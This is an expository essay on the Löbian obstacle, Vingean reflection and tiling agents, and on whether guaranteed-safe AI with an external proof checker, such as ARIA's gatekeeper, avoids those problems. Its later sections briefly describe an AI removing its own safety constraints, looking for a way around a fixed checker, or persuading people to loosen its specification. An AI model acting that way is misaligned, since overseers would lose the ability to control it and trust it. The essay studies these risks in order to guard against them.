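# Does Guaranteed-Safe AI Avoid the Problems of Reflective Stability and Vingean Reflection?

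## The two programmes and the logic behind the question

Friendly AI and guaranteed-safe AI are two research programmes that use mathematical proof to keep a very capable AI system safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky named Friendly AI in the early 2000s, and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, worked on its mathematics through the 2010s. They wanted an agent that could repeatedly rewrite its own program and show, before each rewrite, that its goals would survive. Guaranteed-safe AI took shape under that name in 2024. In its simplest form, the capable AI is left untrusted, and its proposals are carried out only when a verifier outside it can certify them.

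The MIRI researchers ran into two difficulties. The first, which they called the Löbian obstacle, is that a theorem of mathematical logic prevents an agent from justifying trust in its own proof system. The second was that they had no good account of Vingean reflection, which is reliable reasoning about an agent smarter than oneself, whose particular actions one cannot predict. Guaranteed-safe AI seems at first to avoid both difficulties.

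### Why an agent would want proofs about itself

Most formal models of an intelligent agent place it outside its environment. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, start from the fact that a real AI is part of the physical world, so its actions can change its own program. In their model, rewriting the program and leaving it alone are both ordinary actions, and the agent compares them by their consequences. The agent can therefore evaluate a radical redesign the same way it evaluates any other action, but it can no longer assume that its future versions will behave well. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, is built on that assumption, whereas an agent inside its environment has to convince itself that the assumption holds. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate the problem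 with a character named Emmy, who keeps finding new ways to improve herself and wonders how she can be sure that the changes help and that none of them damages her original goals.

Testing and careful argument may be enough to keep an agent's goals intact through a handful of rewrites, but small risks add up over many. Suppose each rewrite has an independent chance *p* of corrupting the goals. The probability that they are intact after *n* rewrites is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a million, which is far better than ordinary software engineering achieves, the probability is about 37% after a million rewrites and below one in 10⁴⁰⁰ after a billion. Independence is a crude assumption, and an agent might notice and repair some of its mistakes, though a mistake in its goals could also change what it regards as needing repair. Still, an agent that expects to modify itself very often needs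 more confidence in each step than informal reasoning seems able to provide.

Proof helps here because its risks do not accumulate with each rewrite. If the agent proves the same property of every successor, the proofs can mislead it if the axioms are false, the proof checker has a bug, or the property was the wrong one to require. These risks are serious, but they are common to all the rewrites.

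Fallenstein and Soares do not expect an AI to run on logic alone. They concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical environment, but argue that it suits source code, which is a mathematical object. MIRI's *New report*, which announces a later paper by the same two researchers, also expresses doubt that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but defends proofs as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. The difficulties below are therefore exact results about a simplified agent, and how far they apply to less idealised agents is a matter of judgement.

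### Theories, proofs and two ways to fail

A *theory*, written T, is a formal system of axioms and rules. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, a set of course notes, defines it as a set of sentences closed under logical consequence. The theories that matter here also have axioms that a computer can recognise. One example is Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the natural numbers. Two of its axioms are *x* + 0 = *x* and *x* + S*y* = S(*x* + *y*), where S*x* is the number after *x*. ZFC set theory is much stronger, and mathematicians can formalise most of mathematics in it.

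A *proof* is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. For example, we can prove that 1 + 1 = 2, writing S0 for 1 and SS0 for 2. The second axiom gives S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), and the first gives S0 + 0 = S0. Substituting gives S0 + S0 = SS0. Finding a proof can take great ingenuity, but checking one takes none, because a short program can compare every line with the axioms and rules. Guaranteed-safe AI relies heavily on this difference.

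A theory is *consistent* if it never proves a contradiction. PA with the extra axiom 1 + 1 = 3 is inconsistent, because it also proves that 1 + 1 is not 3. In classical logic, an inconsistent theory proves every sentence. A theory is *sound* if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger requirement. For example, a theory of the natural numbers whose only axiom is "there are exactly three numbers" is consistent, because no contradiction follows from the axiom, but it is unsound because the axiom is false. A self-modifying agent with a consistent but unsound theory could prove that a dangerous rewrite is safe, without ever deriving a contradiction that would reveal the error.

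### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Logicians can assign a number to every sentence and every proof, so that "this list of lines is a proof of that sentence" becomes a relation between numbers, which PA can express. Here □φ stands for the arithmetical sentence "T proves φ", and ⊥ for a fixed contradiction such as 0 ≠ 0. Thus ¬□⊥ expresses, in T's own language, that T is consistent. By contrast, T ⊢ φ is a statement made outside T that T proves φ.

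Kurt Gödel announced his second incompleteness theorem in 1931. As Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* has it, a consistent formal system that contains a certain amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. In symbols:

If T is consistent, then T ⊬ ¬□⊥.

A theory's proof of its own consistency would be no evidence for it, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. According to the course notes, the theorem matters because of what it implies about *other* theories. ZFC proves everything PA proves, so PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent. A theory stronger than ZFC may prove it, but that would hardly reassure anyone who doubts ZFC. The theorem also gives a sharper example of a consistent but unsound theory: PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, the new axiom is false, but PA cannot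 refute it, so adding it creates no contradiction.

Löb's theorem is the more general result. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the status of a sentence that is equivalent to its own provability. Martin Löb answered three years later by showing that if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* shows why this is surprising. Everything PA proves about the numbers is true, but PA can prove the formal statement "if PA proves φ, then φ" only when it already proves φ.

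The derivation needs three properties of □, which hold for PA and for stronger theories such as ZFC:

- (a) If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ.
- (b) T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- (c) T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

The proof also needs Gödel's diagonal lemma, which can be used to construct sentences that refer to their own provability. Assume that T ⊢ □φ → φ. The lemma supplies a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ", or in symbols, T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ).

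1. T ⊢ L → (□L → φ), which is half of the equivalence.
2. T ⊢ □L → □(□L → φ), from line 1 by (a) and (b).
3. T ⊢ □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 2 by (b).
4. T ⊢ □L → □φ, from line 3 and (c).
5. T ⊢ □L → φ, from line 4 and the assumption.
6. T ⊢ L, from line 5 and the other half of the equivalence.
7. T ⊢ □L, from line 6 by (a).
8. T ⊢ φ, from lines 5 and 7.

The assumption is used once, at line 5, to turn "φ is provable" into "φ". The course notes compare the argument to a joke proof that Santa Claus exists, which starts from the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". If that sentence is true, then its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. This reasoning establishes the conditional, which is the sentence itself, so the sentence is true and Santa Claus exists. Replacing "true" with "provable" turns the paradox into a theorem, because a theory does not ordinarily contain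 the step from "provable" to "true". A theory that does contain this step for a given φ proves that φ.

Gödel's second theorem is the case of Löb's theorem in which φ is a contradiction. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, so a theory that proves its own consistency also proves ⊥. Therefore, no consistent theory T of this strength proves its whole *reflection schema*, which consists of the sentences "if T proves φ, then φ" for every φ. This leads to the Löbian obstacle, which is that an agent that reasons in T cannot justify a successor by trusting whatever the successor proves in T.

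### Trusting an agent one cannot predict

Vingean reflection, named after the writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge, is an agent's reasoning about a successor smarter than itself. The agent cannot foresee each of the successor's actions, because if it could, it would already be as smart as the successor. It must therefore approve the design without knowing in detail what the successor will do.

*Vingean reflection*, an entry in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not foresee its moves or his replies, but they knew how it searched the tree of possible continuations. From this they could reasonably conclude that it would play to win and play effectively. The same sort of reasoning applies within a single mind. A chess player deciding whether to think for another minute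 does not know what the extra thoughts will be (otherwise there would be no need to think them), but must expect them to aim at winning.

In a formal treatment, this constraint means that the agent may mention its successor's actions only inside quantifiers. It can reason that "for every observation, whatever action the successor then takes is safe", but not that "the successor will do A, and A is safe". Programmers already prove statements of this form, for instance that a sorting routine puts every possible list in order, without running it on any list. According to MIRI's announcement, the standard framework of expected utility maximisation does not respect the constraint, and that was a reason for turning to proofs.

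However, relying on proof runs into Löb's theorem. If the successor acts only on what it has proved to be safe, the obvious general argument for trusting it is that whatever it proves is true, which is the reflection schema again. Demski and Garrabrant list Vingean reflection among the open problems of robust delegation, their term for an agent handing its goals to a more intelligent successor. They describe it as the problem of trusting much smarter agents "in spite of the Löbian obstacle to trust".

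### What an agent chooses and what it can prove

An agent has *reflective stability* if, when able to modify itself, it chooses to keep the goals or safeguards in question. A related term is *tiling*, named after the identical tiles that cover a floor. A property tiles if agents that have it approve only successors that also have it. *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for researchers to join work on the subject, uses tiling to test designs. A design fails if an agent built to it would, given the choice, change itself so that it no longer fits the design. One motive for the test is concern about AI systems that would remove their own safety constraints given the chance.

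Reflective stability concerns what an agent chooses, while the Löbian obstacle is a limit on what it can prove. Reflective stability is easy to confuse with the absence of the obstacle, partly because MIRI's work dealt with both at once. The glossary entry *tiling agents* on the discussion site LessWrong, for example, moves within a few lines from whether later agents will keep the original goals to whether the first agent can prove their conclusions true.

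Either can occur without the other. An agent that refuses every change to its program keeps its goals without proving anything. An agent with a flawless proof that a certain successor would keep its off switch may still prefer a different successor if its goals are better served without the switch. Stability can even be defined without mentioning provability. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned technical note and so a weak authority, defines it as the condition that no self-modifying action looks better to the agent than the alternatives by more than some margin ε, and finds that an agent's errors about its own future choices add directly to that margin. Removing the Löbian obstacle would therefore not by itself make an AI want to keep its safeguards.

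### Guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, brought a number of existing proposals together under one definition. They argue that testing cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI, since testers may miss a failure that is there, and that developers should instead supply a quantitative guarantee. Three components produce it:

- a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world;
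- a *safety specification*, a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which supplies a certificate, open to audit, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

For an automatic insulin pump, for example, the world model would describe how doses change a patient's blood sugar, and the specification might require that blood sugar almost never fall below some threshold. The verifier would have to show that the controller meets this requirement for every patient the model covers. If the model leaves out the effect of exercise, the pump can be unsafe even if the proof is correct.

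Dalrymple and colleagues accept three kinds of guarantee: a proof, a reliable upper bound on the probability of harm or, where nothing better is available, an estimate of such a bound that converges as the computation grows. Löb's theorem bears most directly on proofs. Under their definition, the specification should also encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, and the world model should cover all the system's future effects that are relevant to safety, erring on the side of caution where possible.

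With an external verifier, people choose the proof checker and the AI does not rewrite it. The checker examines each proposal on its merits, so a general proof that the AI reasons soundly seems unnecessary, and the AI's own wishes about its future seem to matter less. But if an AI proposes the design of another AI, "all future effects" includes the successor's behaviour, and nobody can list its actions in advance. The fixed parts will also change eventually, because people repair proof checkers, adopt stronger axioms and correct their models of the world, and they may one day want an AI's help in doing so. The question is therefore whether guaranteed-safe AI avoids the problems of reflective stability and Vingean reflection altogether, or only until someone replaces the parts it holds fixed.

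## How the Löbian obstacle stops an agent from approving its successor

Fallenstein and Soares built a small model that shows exactly where an agent's argument for its successor depends on the reflection schema. The agent makes one observation *o* and chooses one action *a*, each from a finite set. An action covers everything the agent does at that moment, including the program it leaves running afterwards.

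### An untrusted proposer and a proof check

The agent evaluates actions with a function EU, where EU(*o*, *a*) is the expected utility, between 0 and 1, of taking action *a* after observing *o*. The function contains essentially all of the agent's knowledge of its environment, as well as its goals. The agent needs only a definition of EU in the language of set theory, so that proofs can refer to it. It does not have to calculate any values of EU, which might be hopelessly difficult.

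The agent also has a fallback policy *f*, which gives a default action *f*(*o*) for each observation, and a proposer that looks for something better. Fallenstein and Soares call the proposer the "suggester" and the whole design the *suggester-verifier architecture*. The proposer may be very intelligent, but the agent does not fully trust it. For each observation, the proposer must supply an action *a* and a formal proof, in a theory T such as ZFC, of the *target theorem*:

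EU(*o*, *a*) ≥ EU(*o*, *f*(*o*)).

The agent checks the proof and takes action *a* if it is valid. If the proof is invalid or the proposer returns an error, the agent takes the fallback action.

This design had the structure of guaranteed-safe AI ten years before Dalrymple and his colleagues defined it. The function EU serves as both the world model and the safety specification, the proof check is the verifier, and the agent follows a fallback policy when it rejects a proposal. However, the proof guarantees only that an action is at least as good as the fallback, so the action could still be dangerous if the fallback is. The proof checker is also part of the agent's own program, so an action can replace it.

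Fallenstein and Soares relate the design to AI researcher Ben Goertzel's goal of an AI that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". A fallback of doing nothing meets the second condition, because doing nothing is unlikely to destroy the world. But it will not solve any pressing problems, so the proposer has to find actions that will.

People who believe that T is sound can trust this agent without knowing how the proposer works. The agent takes either the fallback action or an action that T proves is at least as good. If T is sound, everything it proves is true, so the agent never does worse than the fallback. This argument covers every observation and every possible proposer, even a malicious one, and doesn't require anyone to predict what the agent will do. It is therefore a successful example of people using Vingean reflection to reason about a machine, but the machine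 runs into difficulty when it tries to use the same argument.

### Approving a successor of the same design

Suppose the proposed action *a* is to become a successor with the same architecture. The successor will have its own proposer, fallback policy *f*′, function EU′ and theory T′. After observing *o*′, it will take an action π′(*o*′), which is either one with a valid proof or the fallback action *f*′(*o*′).

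Let P′(*o*′) be the probability that the successor's observation is *o*′. The model also includes a probability *q* that the successor never gets to observe and act in the normal way, for example because something interferes with its hardware. In that case, the expected utility is *v*. Fallenstein and Soares first assume that T can prove what the rewrite leads to:

(1) T ⊢ EU(*o*, *a*) = *q*·*v* + Σ P′(*o*′)·EU′(*o*′, π′(*o*′)),

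where the sum runs over all observations *o*′. In other words, the value of becoming the successor is the average value of what happens next. They also assume that the rewrite would be acceptable even if the successor only ever used its fallback policy:

(2) T ⊢ *q*·*v* + Σ P′(*o*′)·EU′(*o*′, *f*′(*o*′)) ≥ EU(*o*, *f*(*o*)).

For example, suppose the old fallback action is worth 0.5. The successor has a 0.45 probability of making each of two observations, and its fallback action is worth 0.6 after either. With the remaining probability 0.1, something interferes and the outcome is worth 0.2. The expected value of the successor's fallback policy is then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56, which is more than 0.5, so assumption (2) holds.

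The agent still has to rule out that the successor will do something worse than its own fallback. It therefore needs

(3) T ⊢ for every *o*′, EU′(*o*′, π′(*o*′)) ≥ EU′(*o*′, *f*′(*o*′)).

In the example, this would mean that the successor's choice is worth at least 0.6 after either observation, so becoming the successor is worth at least 0.56. In general, (1), (2) and (3) together imply the target theorem, so the proposer can supply a proof that the agent will accept.

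Statement (3) is what people concluded about the original agent, and the agent would like to reach it in the same way. Write φ(*o*′, *a*′) for the inequality EU′(*o*′, *a*′) ≥ EU′(*o*′, *f*′(*o*′)), and □′ for "T′ proves". The human argument relied on the belief that the theory is sound. For the agent to use that belief, T must contain it as the reflection schema for T′, in a form that allows a variable. For every formula ψ(*n*),

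(4) T ⊢ for every number *n*, □′ψ(*n*) → ψ(*n*).

Since there are finitely many observations and actions, we can number them and apply the schema to φ:

(5) T ⊢ for every *o*′ and *a*′, □′φ(*o*′, *a*′) → φ(*o*′, *a*′).

The agent can also read the successor's program. The program takes an action only if it has a valid proof or if the action is the fallback, and T can prove this:

(6) T ⊢ for every *o*′, either □′φ(*o*′, π′(*o*′)) or π′(*o*′) = *f*′(*o*′).

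If the successor has a proof, then by (5) its action really is at least as good as its fallback. If it uses the fallback, the two actions are the same and so are their values. Either way,

(7) T ⊢ for every *o*′, EU′(*o*′, π′(*o*′)) ≥ EU′(*o*′, *f*′(*o*′)),

which is the missing statement (3). The target theorem follows.

The derivation respects the Vingean constraint, because the successor's action π′(*o*′) appears only inside the quantifier "for every *o*′". Most of what it uses is harmless. Assumptions (1) and (2) are about the environment, and (6) is an ordinary fact about a computer program. Only the reflection schema (4) expresses trust in a theory, and the agent needs it to infer "this action is good" from "the successor has a proof that this action is good".

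Demanding a proof of safety for every proposed rewrite doesn't remove the obstacle, because the agent already demands one, and steps (1) to (7) are an attempt to supply it. The difficulty is that the successor's actions are acceptable only because of what it will have proved. The complexity of programs isn't the cause. Programmers can prove that a sorting routine works because its correctness doesn't depend on the routine having proved anything.

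### When both agents use the same theory

If the rewrite only makes the proposer faster, there is no reason to change the logic, so the natural choice is T′ = T. We can use the diagonal lemma to construct a theory that extends ZFC and contains schema (4) for itself, but by Gödel's second theorem such a theory is inconsistent.

The agent uses the schema only for the one formula φ, so perhaps T could contain (4) for φ and nothing else. Löb's theorem shows that even this is too much. Suppose that T proves "for every *o*′ and *a*′, if T proves φ(*o*′, *a*′), then φ(*o*′, *a*′)". If T also proved that φ holds in every case, it would prove each case separately, and each case would then be true. This reasoning can be formalised in T, so T proves "if T proves that φ always holds, then φ always holds". By Löb's theorem, T proves that φ always holds:

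T ⊢ for every *o*′ and *a*′, EU′(*o*′, *a*′) ≥ EU′(*o*′, *f*′(*o*′)).

This means that the successor's fallback policy is the worst possible policy. Suppose that the fallback is to do nothing, and the successor's proposer suggests cutting off a city's water supply. Because of the axiom that was meant to show that the successor's proof check is reliable, T proves that this is at least as good as doing nothing. The check would therefore approve it, along with every other action.

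If both theories are ZFC, which mathematicians generally assume to be consistent, the schema is unavailable and the derivation stops before (5). The agent then takes its fallback action instead of becoming the successor, even if the successor is an obvious improvement. This is the Löbian obstacle in the model. It keeps the agent from making improvements, but it does not lead the agent to accept a bad successor.

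In this finite model, the agent could in principle approve some successors without the schema by running the successor's proposer on every possible observation and checking each resulting proof. T could then prove each case of (7) directly, without assuming that proofs in general lead to truth. But the agent would be doing all the successor's thinking in advance, which Vingean reflection is meant to avoid. Even a 100-bit observation has about 10³⁰ possible values, and the agent would have to run the proposer on each one. If the successor were an exact copy of the agent, the agent would also have to simulate the copy simulating a further copy, and so on without end. The agent therefore needs the reflection schema to rely on proofs it has not seen.

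### The procrastination paradox

An agent that trusts its own future proofs can also go wrong in a way that doesn't look like a logical technicality. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is for a button to be pressed, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its program stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step.

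The agent reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, then at the next step it will either press it or have found an argument that the button will still be pressed later. It concludes that the button gets pressed in both cases, so there is no harm in waiting. At the next step it is in the same position and reasons the same way, so it keeps waiting and never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*, after people who are always planning to do a task later.

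The formal version uses the suggester-verifier architecture with a single possible observation. The fallback action, pressing the button, has utility 1. Waiting has the same utility as the agent's next action. Assume that T contains the reflection schema for itself. The agent's next action is either to press, which has utility 1, or to wait, in which case it has a proof that waiting has utility at least 1. By the schema, that proof's conclusion is true. So T proves that waiting is at least as good as pressing, and the agent accepts this proof at every step.

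The mistake is that each step relies on the next, and the agent acts at none of them. The informal argument resembles a proof by induction with no base case. If the agent had to press the button by some deadline, the argument would fail at the deadline, since the agent could no longer leave the task for later.

This has led some people to doubt that the paradox matters. In *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, one contributor argues that many reasoning systems fail on infinite decision problems and that such problems seem unlikely to arise. This is a fair point about the button, but the paradox is also a test of the agent's reasoning, and an agent that fails it has accepted a proof of something false. Its designers would need a reason to think that it will reach false conclusions only on tasks with no deadline.

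An agent that uses ZFC passes the test. It lacks the reflection schema, so it cannot prove that waiting is acceptable and falls back on pressing the button. Fallenstein and Soares suggest that we can see the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. Waiting and making a harmless rewrite both require the agent to trust proofs that its successor has yet to find, so it refuses to do either. Any way around the obstacle has to permit the rewrite without permitting endless delay.

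### Using a weaker theory after each rewrite

By Löb's theorem, a consistent theory cannot contain the reflection schema for itself, but it can contain the schema for a weaker theory. The simplest way to complete the derivation is to build a tower of theories. The first theory, T₀, is ZFC, and each later theory Tₙ₊₁ is Tₙ plus the reflection schema for Tₙ. Every theory in the tower is consistent if we assume ZFC and that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, which is an infinite set so large that ZFC cannot prove it exists.

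An agent that reasons in T₇ can approve a successor that reasons in T₆, because the reflection schema it needs is among T₇'s axioms. That successor can approve one that reasons in T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent reasons in T₀, which has no reflection schema, so it cannot use the same argument to approve another successor. Keeping the old program also uses up a level, because it counts as a rewrite in this model, and an agent in T₇ that plans to keep using T₇ is relying on the theory it reasons in.

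Starting at a higher level allows more rewrites, but they still run out. An agent that expected to make a billion rewrites could start at level one billion, whose definition is no longer than that of level seven. It could even start with a theory that contains all the finite levels. But this theory does not contain the reflection schema for itself, so the first successor would have to use a particular finite level, which would fix the number of remaining rewrites. Continuing the tower through larger infinite levels doesn't help either, because every descending sequence of ordinals (the numbers that index such levels) ends.

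Each successor can also prove less than the one before. T₁ proves that ZFC is consistent and T₀ does not. The hydra game shows a similar loss if the tower starts from PA instead of ZFC. In this game, a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster, which grows new ones according to a fixed rule. For any particular height of monster, PA can prove that the player wins whatever the order of the cuts, but it cannot prove that the player wins at every height. PA with its own reflection schema added can prove this general statement, because it proves that PA has a proof for each height and the schema lets it infer that the player wins at each one. An agent that moves down one level, from this stronger theory to PA, can no longer prove the general statement. This is an odd result for rewrites meant to make the agent more capable, and Fallenstein and Soares do not consider the tower a satisfactory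 solution.

### The 2013 tiling paper

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, described both the obstacle and the tower a year earlier. Its agents have a goal instead of a utility function. An agent takes an action only if it has proved that the action will either achieve the goal or change nothing of importance. A parent agent can prove that its child will follow this rule, but it cannot conclude that the child's actions will do either. Fallenstein and Soares's version adds observations, expected utility and an explicit fallback policy, but fails at the same step.

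Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also looked for a sequence of theories in which T₀ proves that T₁ is sound, T₁ proves that T₂ is sound, and so on forever. (These theories extend PA and are not the levels of the tower above.) Simply giving each theory the reflection schema for the next makes T₀ inconsistent. Raising every index by one turns a proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁, and T₀ can prove that this always works. T₀ can therefore prove that every theorem of T₀ is also a theorem of T₁. Since T₀ has the reflection schema for T₁, it can then derive its own reflection schema, and by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent.

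A condition on the schema prevents the collapse. Tₙ can apply the schema for Tₙ₊₁ only if *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. For any particular *n*, a short calculation confirms that the condition holds. But the theories cannot prove that it holds for every *n*, since that would amount to proving ZFC consistent. T₀ therefore can no longer justify, in general, raising all the indices. The resulting theories are consistent, and an agent can use them to approve an unlimited series of successors without dropping below the strength of PA.

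A serious drawback of these theories is that they prove false statements. Fallenstein notes in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that they are consistent but unsound. For instance, T₀ proves that some number encodes a contradiction in ZFC. Few mathematicians would want to hand important decisions to an agent that is certain ZFC is inconsistent.

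A better condition would not have fixed the problem. In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, which he calls the Procrastination Theorem. It says that if every theory in an infinite series extends PA and proves the next one sound, then all of them have only *nonstandard models*. This means that the ordinary natural numbers do not satisfy the theories' axioms, and any structure that does contains extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. The button example gives an idea of why. If a consistent theory proves that the agent presses the button at some step, but also proves for each ordinary step that the agent doesn't press it then, the step at which the agent presses it can only be one of the extra numbers. In the same workshop note, Fallenstein gives an infinite sequence that is sound, by restricting what each theory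 proves about the next to a certain class of statements.

### Agents that do not use formal proof

Fallenstein and Soares prove that if T can prove the two assumptions about the environment and contains the reflection schema for T′, then T proves the target theorem. They also prove that the schema makes T inconsistent if T′ is the same theory as T. They do not prove that a real AI would meet the same obstacle, but they expect many features of their analysis to have counterparts in agents that work differently.

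One reason they give for this expectation is that a self-improving AI will probably use some kind of formal logic when it wants to be very confident about a property of its successor's source code. Another is that the informal reasoning about the button mentions no axioms or proof checker, and needs only an agent that trusts its successor's reasoning enough. They also cite a system that Paul Christiano and colleagues designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle by using probabilities instead of proofs. It turned out to suffer from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. This shows that giving up proofs is not enough by itself, though one system is weak evidence about all the others.

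*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) cites Armstrong's 2013 observation that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically. The behaviour of Christiano's system is compatible with this, since an agent can put off pressing the button even if Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it. Armstrong did not show that probabilistic agents tile. Demski and colleagues sketch some basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility under several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making its observations.

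## What a fixed external checker no longer has to prove

The agent in Fallenstein and Soares's model got stuck because it had to approve a successor based on proofs that nobody had found yet. The gate's task in guaranteed-safe AI is easier because every proposal comes with its own proof, and the same checker verifies each one. If a proposal's safety does not depend on what the gate approves later, nobody has to prove anything about those later approvals.

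### One proof at a time

Suppose an AI operates the drain of a 100-litre water tank, and the safety specification is that the tank must never overflow. According to the world model, water enters at up to 5 litres a minute. The fallback policy is to open the drain fully, which lets out at least 5 litres a minute. The tank now contains 40 litres, and the AI proposes to keep the drain shut for ten minutes. It proves that the tank will then contain at most 40 + 10 × 5 = 90 litres, and that the fallback policy can keep the level from rising after that. The proof is only about the tank, the water and the drain, so it would be just as valid if a malicious AI had written it.

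This is the suggester-verifier architecture with the proof checker moved outside the agent. The safety argument still covers every possible proposer, so the operators can switch to a much more capable one without redoing the argument. So Dalrymple and colleagues take no position on how developers produce the AI, and would accept a guarantee for a system whose inner workings nobody understands. They also expect costs to fall, since developers can reuse a specification and a verification method for each new AI system.

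The logic behind this is worth spelling out. Write Prf(*p*, φ) for the arithmetical statement that the list of lines *p* is a proof of φ in T. For any particular *p* and φ,

T ⊢ Prf(*p*, φ) → φ.

If *p* is a proof of φ, then T proves φ, and therefore proves "if Prf(*p*, φ), then φ". If *p* is not a proof of φ, a finite calculation will show this, for instance by finding a faulty line. T can reproduce that calculation, so it proves that Prf(*p*, φ) is false, and therefore proves the conditional. This argument works for each individual list of lines *p*, and Löb's theorem does not block it.

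However, T cannot in general prove the single statement that covers all the lists at once:

for every *p*, Prf(*p*, φ) → φ.

This is equivalent to "if some *p* is a proof of φ, then φ", which is □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication only if T already proves φ. For example, let φ be the contradiction 0 ≠ 0 and let T be ZFC, which we assume is consistent. For any particular list of lines, ZFC can prove that the list is not a proof of 0 ≠ 0, but it cannot prove that no list is a proof of 0 ≠ 0, because it would then prove its own consistency.

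A self-modifying agent needs the general statement that if T proves a proposal safe, then it is safe, whereas a gate checks one particular proof at a time. The gate does not have to derive that conditional in T, because its program releases a proposal whenever the check succeeds. The builders chose that rule because they believe that T is sound. They do not add this belief to T as an axiom, because T would then prove every safety claim the axiom covered, true or false.

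How much the builders have to believe about T depends on what the specification requires. Suppose a computer can run the world model step by step. If the claim "the tank never overflows" is false in the model, the tank overflows at some step of some possible run, and a calculation in T proves that it does. If T also proved the claim, T would be inconsistent. For claims of this kind, the builders therefore need to believe only that T is consistent.

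A claim that something will eventually happen requires more than a consistent theory. For example, the theory PA plus "PA is inconsistent" is consistent if PA is, but it proves that a program searching all PA proofs for a contradiction will find one. If a controller keeps the drain shut until that program succeeds, the theory also proves that the drain will eventually open. A gate that used this theory would approve the controller, and the drain would stay shut forever. Requiring the drain to open within ten minutes removes the problem, because a claim with a deadline can be checked by calculation in T.

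### Checking instead of predicting

A gate also avoids much of the problem of Vingean reflection, because it checks a smarter agent's output instead of predicting it. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a proof, so people need to understand only that code, not the AI or the proof, though whether the code is reliable is a separate question.

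The tank example involves one action at a time, but their formal definition covers a whole *policy*, which gives a probability distribution over actions for every possible history of observations and actions. For each state and action, the world model supplies a set of probability distributions over what happens next, since the modellers may not know which one is correct. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or estimates this number. The system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible range. For example, the number could be the highest probability of an overflow that the world model allows, and the range could be everything below one in a million.

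Nobody can list all the future actions of such a policy, so the proof has to cover them with a quantifier, as Vingean reflection requires. But this does not bring back the Löbian obstacle if the policy is a trained neural network with fixed weights. The network's output is the result of a long calculation, and its safety does not depend on the network having proved anything. A proof in T can treat the network like a sorting routine, though its size may make this impractical. Policies that act on proofs or design other AI systems are harder cases.

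### Keeping the specification out of the AI's reach

Reflective stability matters for an agent that can modify itself, but a gate preserves the safety specification by preventing the AI from changing it. The AI may prefer a laxer specification, and a more capable successor may prefer one even more strongly, but this has no effect if the checker reads the specification from a file that neither can write to. The logic, the world model and the checker's code are protected in the same way. Nobody has to show that the AI's goals will survive a rewrite, because the safety argument does not depend on those goals.

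A fixed external checker provides less than reflective stability would, because an agent that wanted to keep its safeguards would help to maintain them, whereas an AI behind an external checker may look for a way around it. The approach therefore depends on containment, which a proof checker does not provide. Dalrymple and colleagues require the verifier to approve every output, but leave open which containment methods developers should use. They also note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. One remedy they describe is to build up from simple sensors, memory devices and processors that have physics-based proofs of their behaviour and are guaranteed to reveal tampering.

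People can still edit the specification, so an AI that persuaded them to loosen it would not need to edit the file itself. The claim that the AI cannot change the specification therefore depends on people as well as machines, and the builders must either include it in the world model or have some other reason to believe it.

### ARIA's gatekeeper

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research, set out to build a gate of this kind. The programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), calls it a *gatekeeper* and proposes using leading AI models in three ways. They help experts write the world model and the specification in a formal language. They search for proofs that a controller meets the specification. A training process also turns a copy of such a model into a controller that is easier to verify. Once the controller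 is in use, monitors compare incoming data with the world model. When verification fails, a backup policy with stronger guarantees but lower performance takes over.

The proof search can be a black box, because its output is a certificate that a simple, formally verified program can check. The AI that helps with the world model needs closer supervision, since no program can prove that a model matches the world. Dalrymple therefore wants teams of people to audit the models, so the modelling language must be readable by people.

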